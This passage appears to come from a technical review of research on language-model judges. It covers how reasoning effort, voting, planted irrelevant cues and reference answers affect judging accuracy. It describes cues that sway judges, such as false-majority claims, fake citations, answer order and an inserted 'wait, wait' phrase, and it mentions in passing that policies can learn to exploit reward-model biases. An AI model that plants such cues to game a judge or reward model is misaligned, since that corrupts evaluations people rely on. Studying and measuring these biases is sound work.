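*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent judges on recordings of AI agents using a computer. Each of the 305 tasks has subgoals that the agent must complete in order, such as opening a file before editing it. The judge reads the whole recording, often hundreds of screenshots, and decides for each step which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. Human annotators answered the same questions.

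The judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in three sizes (Sol, Terra and Luna, from largest to smallest), at six levels of reasoning effort. The table shows their agreement with the human labels on completion and feasibility, measured by macro-F1 (out of 100), which gives the rarer label as much weight as the common one.

| Reasoning effort | Sol: completed? | Sol: feasible? | Terra: completed? | Terra: feasible? | Luna: completed? | Luna: feasible? |
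|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 67.5 | 82.8 | 65.2 | 81.2 | 58.9 |
| Low | 86.8 | 65.9 | 80.0 | 66.0 | 87.0 | 54.0 |
| Medium | 91.3 | 64.1 | 82.9 | 67.4 | 84.6 | 57.3 |
| High | 93.3 | 65.8 | 86.2 | 63.8 | 86.5 | 58.8 |
| Extra high | 93.8 | 65.3 | 91.6 | 64.5 | 89.6 | 60.4 |
| Maximum | 94.3 | 61.9 | 94.8 | 62.0 | 93.3 | 58.9 |

At maximum effort, all three judges came close to the human score of 97.6 on completion. None came close to the human score of 91.6 on feasibility, and the two larger models did worse on it at maximum effort than with no reasoning. Longer reasoning increased Sol's bias toward optimism. It called a subgoal infeasible in 9.7% of cases with no reasoning and in 5.1% at maximum effort, compared with 15.3% in the human labels.

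Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility is partly subjective, because a menu option that nobody has found yet looks the same as one that doesn't exist. Subjectivity may explain some of the errors, but it can't explain the whole gap, because independent human annotators agreed well about feasibility. The recording may also lack the evidence a judge needs, or the model may tend to assume that a task it is given is possible. Raising the effort cannot distinguish between these explanations.

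Going from no reasoning to the maximum raised Sol's bill for the whole benchmark only from $189 to $250, because most of the cost came from reading the screenshots.

### Where longer reasoning makes little difference

Gemini 3.1 Pro gained nothing from longer reasoning in Grayzel's proof-grading test. It agreed with the human graders 84.0% of the time with about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof, and 84.0% of the time with about 10,400, at four times the cost. Ten of the 200 decisions changed, but the changes cancelled out. Grayzel concludes that the value of reasoning effort depends on the model. However, GPT-OSS-120B started with minimal reasoning, while Gemini's default already included a fair amount, and both finished near 84%. Extra reasoning may therefore help both models up to a similar level of agreement, which Gemini had already reached at its default setting.

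Some of the remaining disagreement in this test was not clearly the judge's fault. Grayzel asked GPT-5.5 to regrade 40 proofs on which a rule requiring three cheaper judges to be unanimous had disagreed with the human graders, without telling it either verdict. It agreed with the humans on 22 and with the judges on 18. The scoring scale was also a problem, because the judges could award only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, with 6 as the pass mark. Of the 45 proofs they wrongly passed, 32 had received a 4 or a 5 from the human grader. Longer reasoning would not have let the judges award those marks.

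*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found no benefit from extra effort in ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The judges marked answers to 600 very difficult questions as correct or incorrect, at low effort and the default medium effort. On average, the effort setting changed a judge's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

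This October 2026 result is weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of models. Every judge had the verified answer in its prompt, so it mostly had to decide whether two answers meant the same thing. Average accuracy was already 96.5%, and the comparison did not include judges with reasoning switched off. On 553 of the 600 items, at least 90% of the 60 judge set-ups agreed, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff used that shared verdict as the correct label. A mistake made by nearly all of the judges would therefore have counted as correct. On the other 47 items, which people resolved by hand, changing the reasoning effort altered 13.5% of the verdicts but shifted accuracy by only 0.3 points. Replacing the judge with a different model altered 36.5% of the verdicts.

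Older judges sometimes did better without written reasoning. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) tested a way to get the effect of repeated judging from a single call. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score, so a program can average the scores, weighted by probability, instead of taking the most likely one. The average beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. With averaging, judges that gave a score immediately beat judges that reasoned first in 30 of 40 cases. A plausible reason is that a judge that has just argued for a score puts nearly all the probability on it, so averaging adds little information.

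In their comparison of Qwen3 judges, Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning helped most in mathematics and code. They also read individual cases and found that reasoning made no difference when the better answer was obvious. On short factual questions, the judge usually reached the same verdict with or without reasoning. Reasoning sometimes did harm because the judge widened the scope of its evaluation and gave weight to irrelevant considerations. Testing whether reasoning also protects a judge from deliberately planted cues requires a different kind of experiment.

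Extra reasoning also helps models solve some kinds of problems more than others. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) collected 151 results on seven benchmarks and divided the percentage points of accuracy gained from reasoning by the factor by which it multiplied the number of tokens. This ratio was highest for contest mathematics and low for tests that rely mainly on recalling knowledge. Even on demanding questions, it shrank as effort rose. Moving GPT-5.5 from high to extra-high effort added 0.3 points on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The benchmarks tested solving rather than judging, but a judge that has to recall a date or work through a proof faces much the same task.

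### Samples that repeat one mistake

Shen and Yao (2026) argue in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* that more computing by the same model adds little independent evidence, because the model's errors persist. They looked for persistent errors in repeated answers to the same question, during one long piece of reasoning, and in the model's choice between two of its own answers. Most of their experiments test how the model solves problems, but the last one tests it as a judge.

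One experiment on repeated answers sampled several models 20 times on each multiple-choice question and examined the questions on which the most common answer was wrong. The wrong samples clustered on one option more than random choice would predict, and on many questions they all chose the same one. The clustering was stronger in larger models and in reasoning models. Some of it comes from how the questions were selected, since a wrong answer is more likely to be the most common one when the wrong samples agree.

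Shen and Yao tested whether reasoning corrects a mistaken first impression by having models answer a question immediately and then again after full reasoning. On MuSR, which asks questions about short stories, Qwen3-8B's first answer was wrong 42% of the time, and it gave the same wrong answer after reasoning in 62% of those cases. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, its first answer was wrong 52% of the time, but it repeated the mistake in only 26% of those cases. A much larger Qwen model, with 80 billion parameters, repeated its wrong first answers at similar rates (59% on MuSR and 32% on MMLU-Pro).

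Full reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 48% for immediate answers to 71%, but on MuSR only from 58% to 60%. By these figures, wrong first answers that the model kept after reasoning account for about half of the final errors on MMLU-Pro and two-thirds on MuSR. The experiment does not establish whether the model kept them because its reasoning was biased toward them or because it lacked the knowledge or ability to find the right answer.

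Longer reasoning can also lead a model away from a correct answer. On one problem from a mathematics benchmark, a model found the correct minimum value of 6 partway through its reasoning, then changed its answer to 7 because of a faulty symmetry argument. Shen and Yao collected cases in which a model was already confident in an intermediate answer but gave a different final one. They then asked Qwen3-8B to choose between the two answers without labelling which was which, and balanced the order of the answers.

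When the earlier and later answers disagreed, the model chose the later one in 97.7% of 43 cases on MuSR and 95.1% of 61 cases on MMLU-Pro. When only the earlier answer was correct, it chose correctly in none of the MuSR cases and 6.7% of the MMLU-Pro cases, and it was almost completely confident in its wrong choices. Always taking the later answer would have done at least as well, so the extra call to the judge added nothing. The samples are small, but the preference is too lopsided to be due to chance.

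Models judging another model's answers showed the same preference. Shen and Yao showed the complete reasoning behind both answers to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini, and the majority of the three chose the later answer in more than 90% of cases. When the judges instead saw summaries of about equal length, the share fell to 70% on MuSR and 62% on MMLU-Pro, so the length or polish of the later reasoning must have swayed them. But the summaries hardly improved the judges' accuracy on MuSR and lowered it from 73% to 65% on MMLU-Pro.

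Stopping early does not always help either. A method that ends the reasoning once the model seems confident lowered Qwen3-8B's average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 72.5% to 70.6%.

### Asking other models to solve the question

Shen and Yao use a quantity that they call the truth margin to explain when more votes help. Let p be the average probability that a voter answers the question correctly, and let κ be the share of the expected wrong votes that go to the most popular wrong answer. The truth margin is

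Δ = p − κ(1 − p).

Δ is the expected vote share of the correct answer minus that of its strongest rival. If the votes are independent, adding more makes the correct answer increasingly likely to win when Δ is positive and increasingly likely to lose when Δ is negative.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. If half of its wrong answers are the same, Δ is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and voting will eventually pick the correct answer even though most of the votes are wrong. If 90% of its wrong answers are the same, Δ is 0.4 − 0.54 = −0.14, and voting will eventually pick that wrong answer. Asking the same model more often changes neither p nor κ, but asking different models can change both.

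The formula also shows a disadvantage of yes-or-no judging. A judge that can only accept or reject an answer has one way to be wrong, so κ is always 1 and the margin is positive only if p exceeds one half. When models answer an open question, their mistakes can be spread over many answers, so the correct answer can win with less than half the vote.

Shen and Yao propose a remedy called DIA, which uses models to solve the question instead of judging answers. If the base model's intermediate and final answers agree, the system returns that answer. If they differ, three other models solve the question without seeing either answer or each other's work, and their votes decide between the two. If at least two of the three agree on a different answer, the system returns that one.

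The other models were the same three that had compared the reasoning, and the system used them on about 17% of questions. Average accuracy over the seven benchmarks rose from 70.8% to 73.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 72.5% to 75.0% for Qwen3-8B. The largest gain was 7 points, for Qwen3-4B on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. The system used about 2.6 times as many tokens as the base model alone. When Qwen3-4B instead judged a group of models' answers and picked one, it averaged 71.5%, so counting independent answers worked better than having this model evaluate them.

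Shen and Yao tested whether the three solvers had to be different models by replacing them with three fresh samples of Qwen3-8B. On MuSR, correct decisions in the 43 disagreements fell only slightly, from 24 to 22. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, another test that requires combining facts, correct decisions fell from 14 of 26 to 5, and on MuSiQue, accuracy on the disputed questions fell from 55% to 25%.

Shen and Yao attribute the difference to errors that samples from the same model share. A difference in ability explains it at least as well, because Llama-3.3-70B is much larger than Qwen3-8B. On the two tests with large losses, the mixed panel also solved every question that the Qwen panel solved. We would expect this if the mixed panel were stronger, whereas panels of equal ability with different weaknesses would each solve some questions that the other missed. The comparison also puts Qwen3-8B at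 a disadvantage because it uses only questions on which that model had already changed its answer.

A stronger base model makes the comparison fairer. With the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model and the same three solvers, DIA still raised accuracy from 66.0% to 68.5% on MuSR (five more correct answers out of 200) and from 76.9% to 78.0% on MMLU-Pro (four more out of 350).

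## Experiments that plant an irrelevant cue

To separate bias from other causes of persistent error, researchers have a judge compare the same two answers twice, once unchanged and once with a cue that has nothing to do with quality. The cue might be a different order, some padding, a cited authority or a claim about what most people prefer. The judge has the same knowledge both times, so if its verdicts change more often than chance would explain, the cue must be responsible. Repeating the test with a judge that reasons for longer shows whether the extra reasoning reduces the cue's effect.

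### One item, step by step

In one item from *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), a user asks a chatbot how far it is from Paris. Answer A explains that an AI has no physical location and so can't answer. Answer B is only "I am not sure how far I am from Paris", which wrongly implies there is a distance to know. The dataset labels A as the better answer.

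The judge first compares two answers with nothing added to the prompt. The researchers then add a sentence at the end of the prompt claiming that 90% of people think Assistant B is better, and have the judge compare the answers again to see whether its verdict changes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose A despite the added sentence and wrote that popularity is not a measure of accuracy. In other tests, the researchers swap the two answers, attach an invented citation to one of them, or replace the labels A and B with the names of a weak and a strong model.

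The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the cue is present. If yᵢ is the verdict on item i without the cue and ŷᵢ the verdict with it, then for N items

robustness rate = (number of items with ŷᵢ = yᵢ) / N.

A cue that changes 38 verdicts out of 100 gives a rate of 0.62.

This rate includes changes that happen by chance as well as those caused by the cue. Lukassen and colleagues therefore send every original prompt twice. If a judge repeats 95% of its verdicts when the prompt is unchanged and 80% when the cue is added, they attribute the 15-point difference to the cue and call it the excess. Which answer carries the cue also matters, because a judge that distrusts citations will look accurate if the fake citation is always on the worse answer. Its bias will show only when the citation is on the better one.

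### Reasoning models and their non-reasoning relatives

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared two reasoning models with closely related models that do not reason before answering: DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and a reasoning version of Llama 3.3 70B with Llama 3.3 itself. They also tested GPT-4o, another non-reasoning model. They used eight sets of 100 items. Four sets contained pairs of answers with a preference label, and four contained multiple-choice questions on mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology.

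On the preference set Emerton-DPO, which gave the most striking result, DeepSeek-R1 picked the better answer 73% of the time, but only 37% when the prompt claimed that most people favoured the worse one. Its robustness rate was 0.62, so about 38 verdicts in 100 changed, nearly all of them from right to wrong.

Wang and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning does not protect a judge from a false majority, but in their results the reasoning models lost less accuracy than their non-reasoning counterparts. On average across the four preference sets, the false majority lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 32.5 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1's by 20.5. It lowered Llama 3.3's accuracy by 36.5 points and that of its reasoning version by 27.8. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, lost only 7.3 points. Reasoning may have helped somewhat, but some other difference between the models mattered much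 more.

On the factual questions, the false majority hardly changed average accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 kept 82% to 93% of its verdicts, depending on the subject, compared with 74% to 90% for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-R1 was also far more accurate, scoring 92% in mathematics against 56%, and a judge that can work out the answer has less reason to follow a majority. The reasoning version of Llama had no such advantage in accuracy and changed its answers more often than the ordinary version in all four subjects.

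Answer order had a large effect on accuracy in the preference sets. On Emerton-DPO, DeepSeek-R1 was right 85% of the time when the better answer came second and 60% when it came first. DeepSeek-V3 favoured the second answer even more, scoring 93% when the better answer came second and 39% when it came first, so reasoning before the verdict can't be the only cause. On the chemistry questions, moving the correct option from first to last place changed DeepSeek-R1's accuracy only from 92% to 91%.

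Wang and colleagues suspect that the models prefer later answers because their training data contains long pieces of reasoning that lead up to a final answer, which might teach them to treat whatever comes last as the conclusion. They tested this by inserting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, which made the DeepSeek models favour the second answer more. They call this superficial reflection bias because the phrase merely sounds like reflection.

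The results for authority were less consistent. When Wang and colleagues attached a fake reference to the worse answer, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on Emerton-DPO rose from 68% to 81%. When the prompt claimed that a renowned professor supported a wrong option, the model's accuracy on history questions fell from 69% to 52%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reference may prompt the model to check an answer more carefully. Lukassen and colleagues offer evidence for a simpler explanation. They tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each answer without writing any text, so they cannot check an answer through written reasoning. A fake citation on the worse answer raised a typical model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, and one on the better answer lowered it to 41%. These models apparently marked down any answer with a suspicious citation, and DeepSeek-R1 may have done the same.

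Small differences in Wang and colleagues' results mean little, because DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on chemistry with no cue was 76% in the experiment on false majorities and 95% in the one on distracting sentences.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Later in 2025, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues reported a clearer benefit in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode on and off, which avoids comparing models with different training. They applied six kinds of cue to pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set for judges and reward models. On average, the judge kept 91% of its verdicts with reasoning and 85% without.

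Reasoning improved consistency much more on mathematics and code than on ordinary chat. When the answers were swapped, consistency on RewardBench's reasoning items, which are mathematics and code, rose from 76% without reasoning to 96% with it. On chat items, it was 95% with or without reasoning. Under a false majority, reasoning raised consistency by 11 points on mathematics and code and by about 1 point on chat.

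Part of the 6-point overall gain from reasoning may come from steadier verdicts in general rather than resistance to particular cues. One of the six cues was a meaningless remark, for example that one assistant volunteers at an animal shelter. Without reasoning, the judge kept 89.2% of its verdicts after such a remark and 86.6% after a false claim about the majority. With reasoning, it kept 93.8% and 91.8%. The majority claim therefore lowered the share of verdicts kept by about 2.6 points more than the irrelevant remark did without reasoning, and by 2.0 points more with it. Jayarao and colleagues did not subtract the verdict changes that would occur if the judge simply repeated the comparison without a cue, so it is unclear how much of the gain is just lower noise.

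The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Wang and colleagues mostly compare a reasoning model with itself before and after the cue is added, and it does badly with the cue. But on the preference sets, the reasoning model usually does better than its non-reasoning counterpart, as Jayarao and colleagues also found.

The type of task probably explains much of the remaining difference. Cues mostly change close decisions. In most of the tests that Lukassen and colleagues ran on typed decision models, 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9. Reasoning can turn a close decision into a clear one when the judge can work through a calculation, but there is less to work out when both answers are acceptable and the label records somebody's taste, so the cue keeps its influence.

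Studies of tasks other than judging fit this explanation. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) asked questions whose answers were in a collection of documents, and the position of the relevant document affected reasoning models' performance less. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) used choices that reveal preferences such as risk aversion, and so have no correct answer. Written reasoning increased the estimated position bias in three of four small models. In the fourth, it reversed the direction of the bias and made it larger.

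### Rates for twelve biases

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, present a broader test, JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 biases and 18 judges. They started with pairs of answers that people had compared. For style biases, a language model added the cue to the worse answer and removed it from the better one, and a second model discarded pairs in which the better answer was no longer better. For the other biases, they swapped the answers, added a sentence to the prompt, or stated a gender or race in front of the better answer.

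Their measure is the percentage of initially correct verdicts that become wrong once the cue is present. The table gives it for five judges. Three of them, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are reasoning models.

| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 66.0 | 13.0 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 11.2 |
| Cited authority | 28.2 | 5.8 | 10.6 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
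| Attractive formatting | 41.1 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 13.7 | 22.1 |
| Confident tone | 35.3 | 9.0 | 11.6 | 10.3 | 5.9 |
| Agreement with the user | 39.7 | 11.9 | 9.2 | 14.8 | 8.1 |
| Emotional tone | 22.3 | 3.0 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| Specific-looking detail | 45.5 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| Stated gender | 16.3 | 13.4 | 8.9 | 18.9 | 10.3 |
| Stated race | 21.7 | 16.9 | 13.7 | 25.5 | 12.7 |
| False majority | 43.6 | 22.6 | 15.1 | 8.8 | 19.5 |
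| Reflective phrase | 13.5 | 8.7 | 11.4 | 8.5 | 11.9 |
| Position | 52.8 | 25.4 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| Overall | 35.2 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 12.3 | 10.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning helps reduce bias. This is doubtful as a general rule, because Kimi K2 does not reason at length but had almost the same overall rate as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. It was much more sensitive to position than the three reasoning models and somewhat more sensitive to a false majority, but less sensitive to length than two of them. Two reward models from the Skywork series, which score without reasoning, had a rate of 11.4% on the nine biases that apply to them. Zhou and colleagues credit the models' large, carefully filtered training data.

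These rates also include changes that would have happened by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times in 4,504 comparisons, but it went from wrong to right 291 times, so the cues lowered its accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right 118 times, a loss of more than 21 points.

### Newer judges have different biases

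Lukassen and colleagues ran their tests in October 2026 on two judges from 2024 and five current ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Position bias had almost disappeared in the current judges. Swapping the answers changed at most 6 in 100 of their verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37 and 21 for the older two. GPT-3.5 Turbo had favored padded answers, but all five current judges marked them down, and the better answer often lost once it was padded. Citations and emotional tone affected the current judges at least as much as the 2024 judges.

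The result for tone may overstate the bias. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. Such a rewrite can also make an explanation less clear, and a judge can fairly mark it down for that.

Position bias also persists in some recent models. *BayesJudge* (2026) had models compare summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 both times chose whichever summary came second in 794 cases, and whichever came first in one case. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38.

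The design of Lukassen and colleagues does not isolate the effect of reasoning, but two comparisons offer weak evidence, and they point in different directions. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which reasoned before answering at a low effort setting, were no less biased on average than the other three current judges, which did not reason. Qwen3.8-27B, used as an ordinary judge that writes a short explanation before its verdict, changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance under a false majority. Two typed decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B, which write nothing, changed 26 and 27. The explanation may have protected the judge, but the extra training that turned Qwen into a decision model could also have caused the difference.

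### Varying the amount of reasoning

Comparing a model's answers with reasoning on and off doesn't show whether more reasoning would help further. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tried to measure how bias changes with the amount of reasoning. The test used 30 short descriptions of management decisions, five for each of six biases known from human psychology, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a later estimate. Seven models from four families answered each question with and without the biasing element, ten times per setting, for 12,350 calls in total.

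The models answered on a scale of n options. If μ₀ is the average answer without the biasing element and μ₁ the average with it, the bias score is

s = k(μ₁ − μ₀)/(n − 1),

where k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. For example, if a high number in the text moves the average answer from 5.0 to 6.6 on an 11-point scale, s is 0.16. This is about the average that Kraishan found for anchoring.

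The reasoning models received limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens, but the limits had little effect on how much they reasoned. The table shows the average number of tokens each model used.

| Token limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
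| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Kraishan therefore compared the size of the bias with the number of tokens actually used and found no reliable decrease in any model. Reasoning models were also no less biased than their non-reasoning counterparts. Their bias was an estimated 0.031 larger (95% interval −0.010 to +0.074). Typical scores were around 0.25 to 0.30 in size, so a large benefit from reasoning is unlikely on these questions.

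Adding an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring on all five items that tested it. With only five items, the result falls just short of the usual standard of significance (p = .057). The average reduction was small, 0.015 on a score of about 0.16. The result is interesting mainly because more reasoning produced no measurable reduction.

These results are only indirect evidence about judges because the models were making management decisions, not comparing answers. A pull towards an irrelevant number may also behave differently from a preference for long answers. For most of the models, the number of tokens varied too little to show what several times more reasoning would do.

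In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had AI judges read one answer and choose a score from a list of descriptions, and they varied the order of the list. When grading summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last description 31% of the time and the first 12% of the time, although each score appeared equally often in each position. They also varied reasoning effort. When GPT-OSS-20B graded stories, the statistic that measures this bias fell from 151 at low effort to 43 at medium, then rose to 58 at high.

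Comparisons of long and short reasoning can mislead if the experiment did not control the length. *Value Leakage* (2026), which examined how models' own values influence their numerical estimates, found that longer reasoning by Claude Opus 4.7 was associated with less bias on eight of nine questions. But the model's first estimate seemed to affect both the length of the reasoning and the size of the bias, so the extra reasoning may not have reduced the bias. *Tampered ML* (2026), which asks models to choose between a sound research design and one with a planted flaw, found that several models reasoned for longer, and were less confident, when the sound design came second. In such data, long reasoning may result from the order rather than protect against its effects.

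### Reading the verdict from the first token

The way a program extracts a verdict can create position bias that the judge would not otherwise show. To save computing, a program can take as the verdict whichever label, X or Y, is more probable as the first token of the judge's reply. This works if the judge was about to write a label. If it was about to begin an explanation, the program still records a verdict, even though the judge has not yet compared the answers.

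Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, compared reading a judge's verdict from its first token with reading it from the written reply. They used 924 pairs of answers on which small Qwen3 judges would not have opened with a verdict in both orders. When the two answers swapped places, the first-token verdict changed on 89.7% of these pairs and the written verdict on 47.5%. On 827 of the 829 pairs where the first-token verdict changed, it favoured whichever answer came first.

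The shortcut changed accuracy by less than one point in seven of ten test conditions. Whichever method the researchers used, the judges were close to guessing on the pairs that caused the problem. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss the problem, and one who uses the shortcut to measure position bias will overestimate the bias. Any study that takes non-reasoning judges' verdicts from the first token and reasoning judges' verdicts from their finished text would also exaggerate the benefit of reasoning.

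Villuri and colleagues could measure the effect only in Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, because the Llama and Phi judges in the test nearly always began with a verdict. Small details affect how often a judge does this. When Qwen3-8B had to answer with 1 or 2 instead of X or Y, it opened with a verdict in both orders on 68% of pairs, up from 51%.

### Remedies aimed at the bias

Swapping the order of the answers is the most dependable remedy for position bias. If a judge gives each answer a probability, a developer can run it in both orders and average each answer's probabilities. This doubles the number of judge calls. Averaging changed the accuracy of Lukassen and colleagues' typed decision models by −0.2 to +3.8 points.

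Repeating the same prompt improves a judge's scores much less than using the same amount of computing to vary the order of the score descriptions. Xu and colleagues averaged ten scores from a judge, each given with the descriptions in a different order, and measured how closely the average agreed with human ratings. Ten runs in one fixed order achieved only 8% of the improvement from ten different orders, while three different orders achieved 70% and five achieved 87%. The randomness setting was zero, so the repeated runs were nearly identical. Raising it would have made the runs vary, but more randomness left the bias unchanged.

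Telling a judge to ignore a bias works less reliably. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, telling the judge to ignore the order of the options left the bias at 99% of its original size, and telling it to check the answer step by step left the bias at 92%. Including two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias to 66%.

Instructions helped more against a false majority. On a preference set called Truthy-DPO, the false majority lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 63% to 50%. Wang and colleagues raised it to 57% by asking the model to reflect on whether it was biased, to 68% by warning it about specific biases, and to 75% by showing it five examples of unbiased judging. The 75% calls for some caution because it is well above the 63% the model scored without any cue. The majority was always wrong in this test, so a judge that had learned to pick whatever the majority rejected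 would also have done very well.

Training against the biases produced the largest reductions. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on comparisons in which the worse answer often carried a misleading cue. The share of its correct verdicts that a cue could overturn fell from 26.9% to 10.8%, while the same training without the misleading cues lowered it only to 20.7%. Written reasoning contributed less, since the rate still fell to 14.3% in a version that first learned to give its verdict directly, without copying another model's reasoning. Similar training lowered the rate for reward models from more than 30% to about 10%, which matters because a policy can learn to exploit such cues.

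However, the trained judges may have overcorrected. Qwen2.5-7B was right in 77.4% of the comparisons with a cue and 72.1% of those without one. A judge that ignored the cues should do about equally well on both. In most of the tests the cue favoured the worse answer, so the judge could have gained the extra points by treating length, confidence or a citation as a sign of a bad answer. Putting the same cues on the better answers would test this, and Lukassen and colleagues recommend doing so for every judge.

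## Experiments that supply or withhold the answer

The experiments with planted cues change how an answer looks but not what the judge knows. To measure missing knowledge, researchers instead have a judge grade the same answers with and without a reference answer. A reference also reduces the reasoning a judge has to do, so an improvement points to missing knowledge only if longer reasoning would not have produced it too. For example, a judge that could have solved a problem in ten thousand tokens may do better when the prompt contains the solution, even though it already knew every fact it needed.

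One accounting question contains both a gap that reasoning can fill and one that it can't. A firm leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year, and wants to know how the lease affects its 2023 accounts. The payments total $21,000, or $10,500 a year, so the nine months in 2023 cost $7,875, of which the firm still owes $4,875 at the end of December. A judge can work out these figures by arithmetic, but the method is right only because an accounting standard, IFRS 16, allows a simplified treatment for leases of low-value items. A judge that never learned of this exemption can't discover it by repeating the calculation. Reasoning also can't supply a recent event (who won an election held after the judge's training ended), an obscure fact (the year a village bridge opened) or a private record (whether a customer has paid an invoice).

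### Questions the judge cannot answer itself

For *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues had financial professionals write 160 questions with full reference answers, including the lease question and one about the exemption itself. Each took about an hour to write and check. The test also included 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, the test set that Zheng and colleagues used in 2023. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts marked the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. Krumdick and colleagues left out the 14% on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

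Five of the six models then judged the answers with no reference, with a reference the judge had written itself, and with a human-written one. The judges could reason step by step, and each verdict was the majority of five runs, so noise explains little of the results that follow.

The judges had also answered the questions themselves, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong. The table shows how well the judges agreed with the experts when choosing between a correct and an incorrect answer, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

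| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
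| Qwen 2.5 7B | Incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Incorrect | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on the questions it had itself got wrong. A human reference closed most of the gap, so the answers to those questions can't have been much harder to read or compare. When GPT-4o graded answers one at a time, a human reference raised its agreement on the questions it had got wrong from 0.16 to 0.81. The small Qwen 2.5 7B with human references could outperform GPT-4o without them.

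A judge that writes its own reference answer before grading uses more computation. In these comparisons, doing so helped all five judges, but only on questions they could answer. In a 2023 result, GPT-4 graded simple mathematics much better after writing its own solution, but it could presumably solve most of those problems, so the improvement probably doesn't extend to problems it can't solve. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4 references that come with the 40 MT-Bench questions and found a wrong answer or faulty reasoning in 15 of them.

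The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from facts the judges didn't know. A human-written reference answer to the lease question supplies both the exemption and the arithmetic, and a judge may have needed only one of them. The judges also date from 2024 or earlier, and a current model that reasons for longer could probably derive some of the answers these judges had to be given.

A reference needs to be correct, but a model can write it. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' agreement with the experts was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which the experts had checked. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had edited to contain a mistake. A developer can therefore leave much of the writing to a model but still needs to have the references checked.

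### Larger tests and newer judges

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models as judges on 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning. Each question came with one correct and one incorrect answer for the judge to mark, so guessing would score 50%. Withholding the reference answer lowered the accuracy of 11 judges by 5.6 to 19 percentage points. The other judge, a model with 1 billion parameters, did worse than guessing with or without the reference answer.

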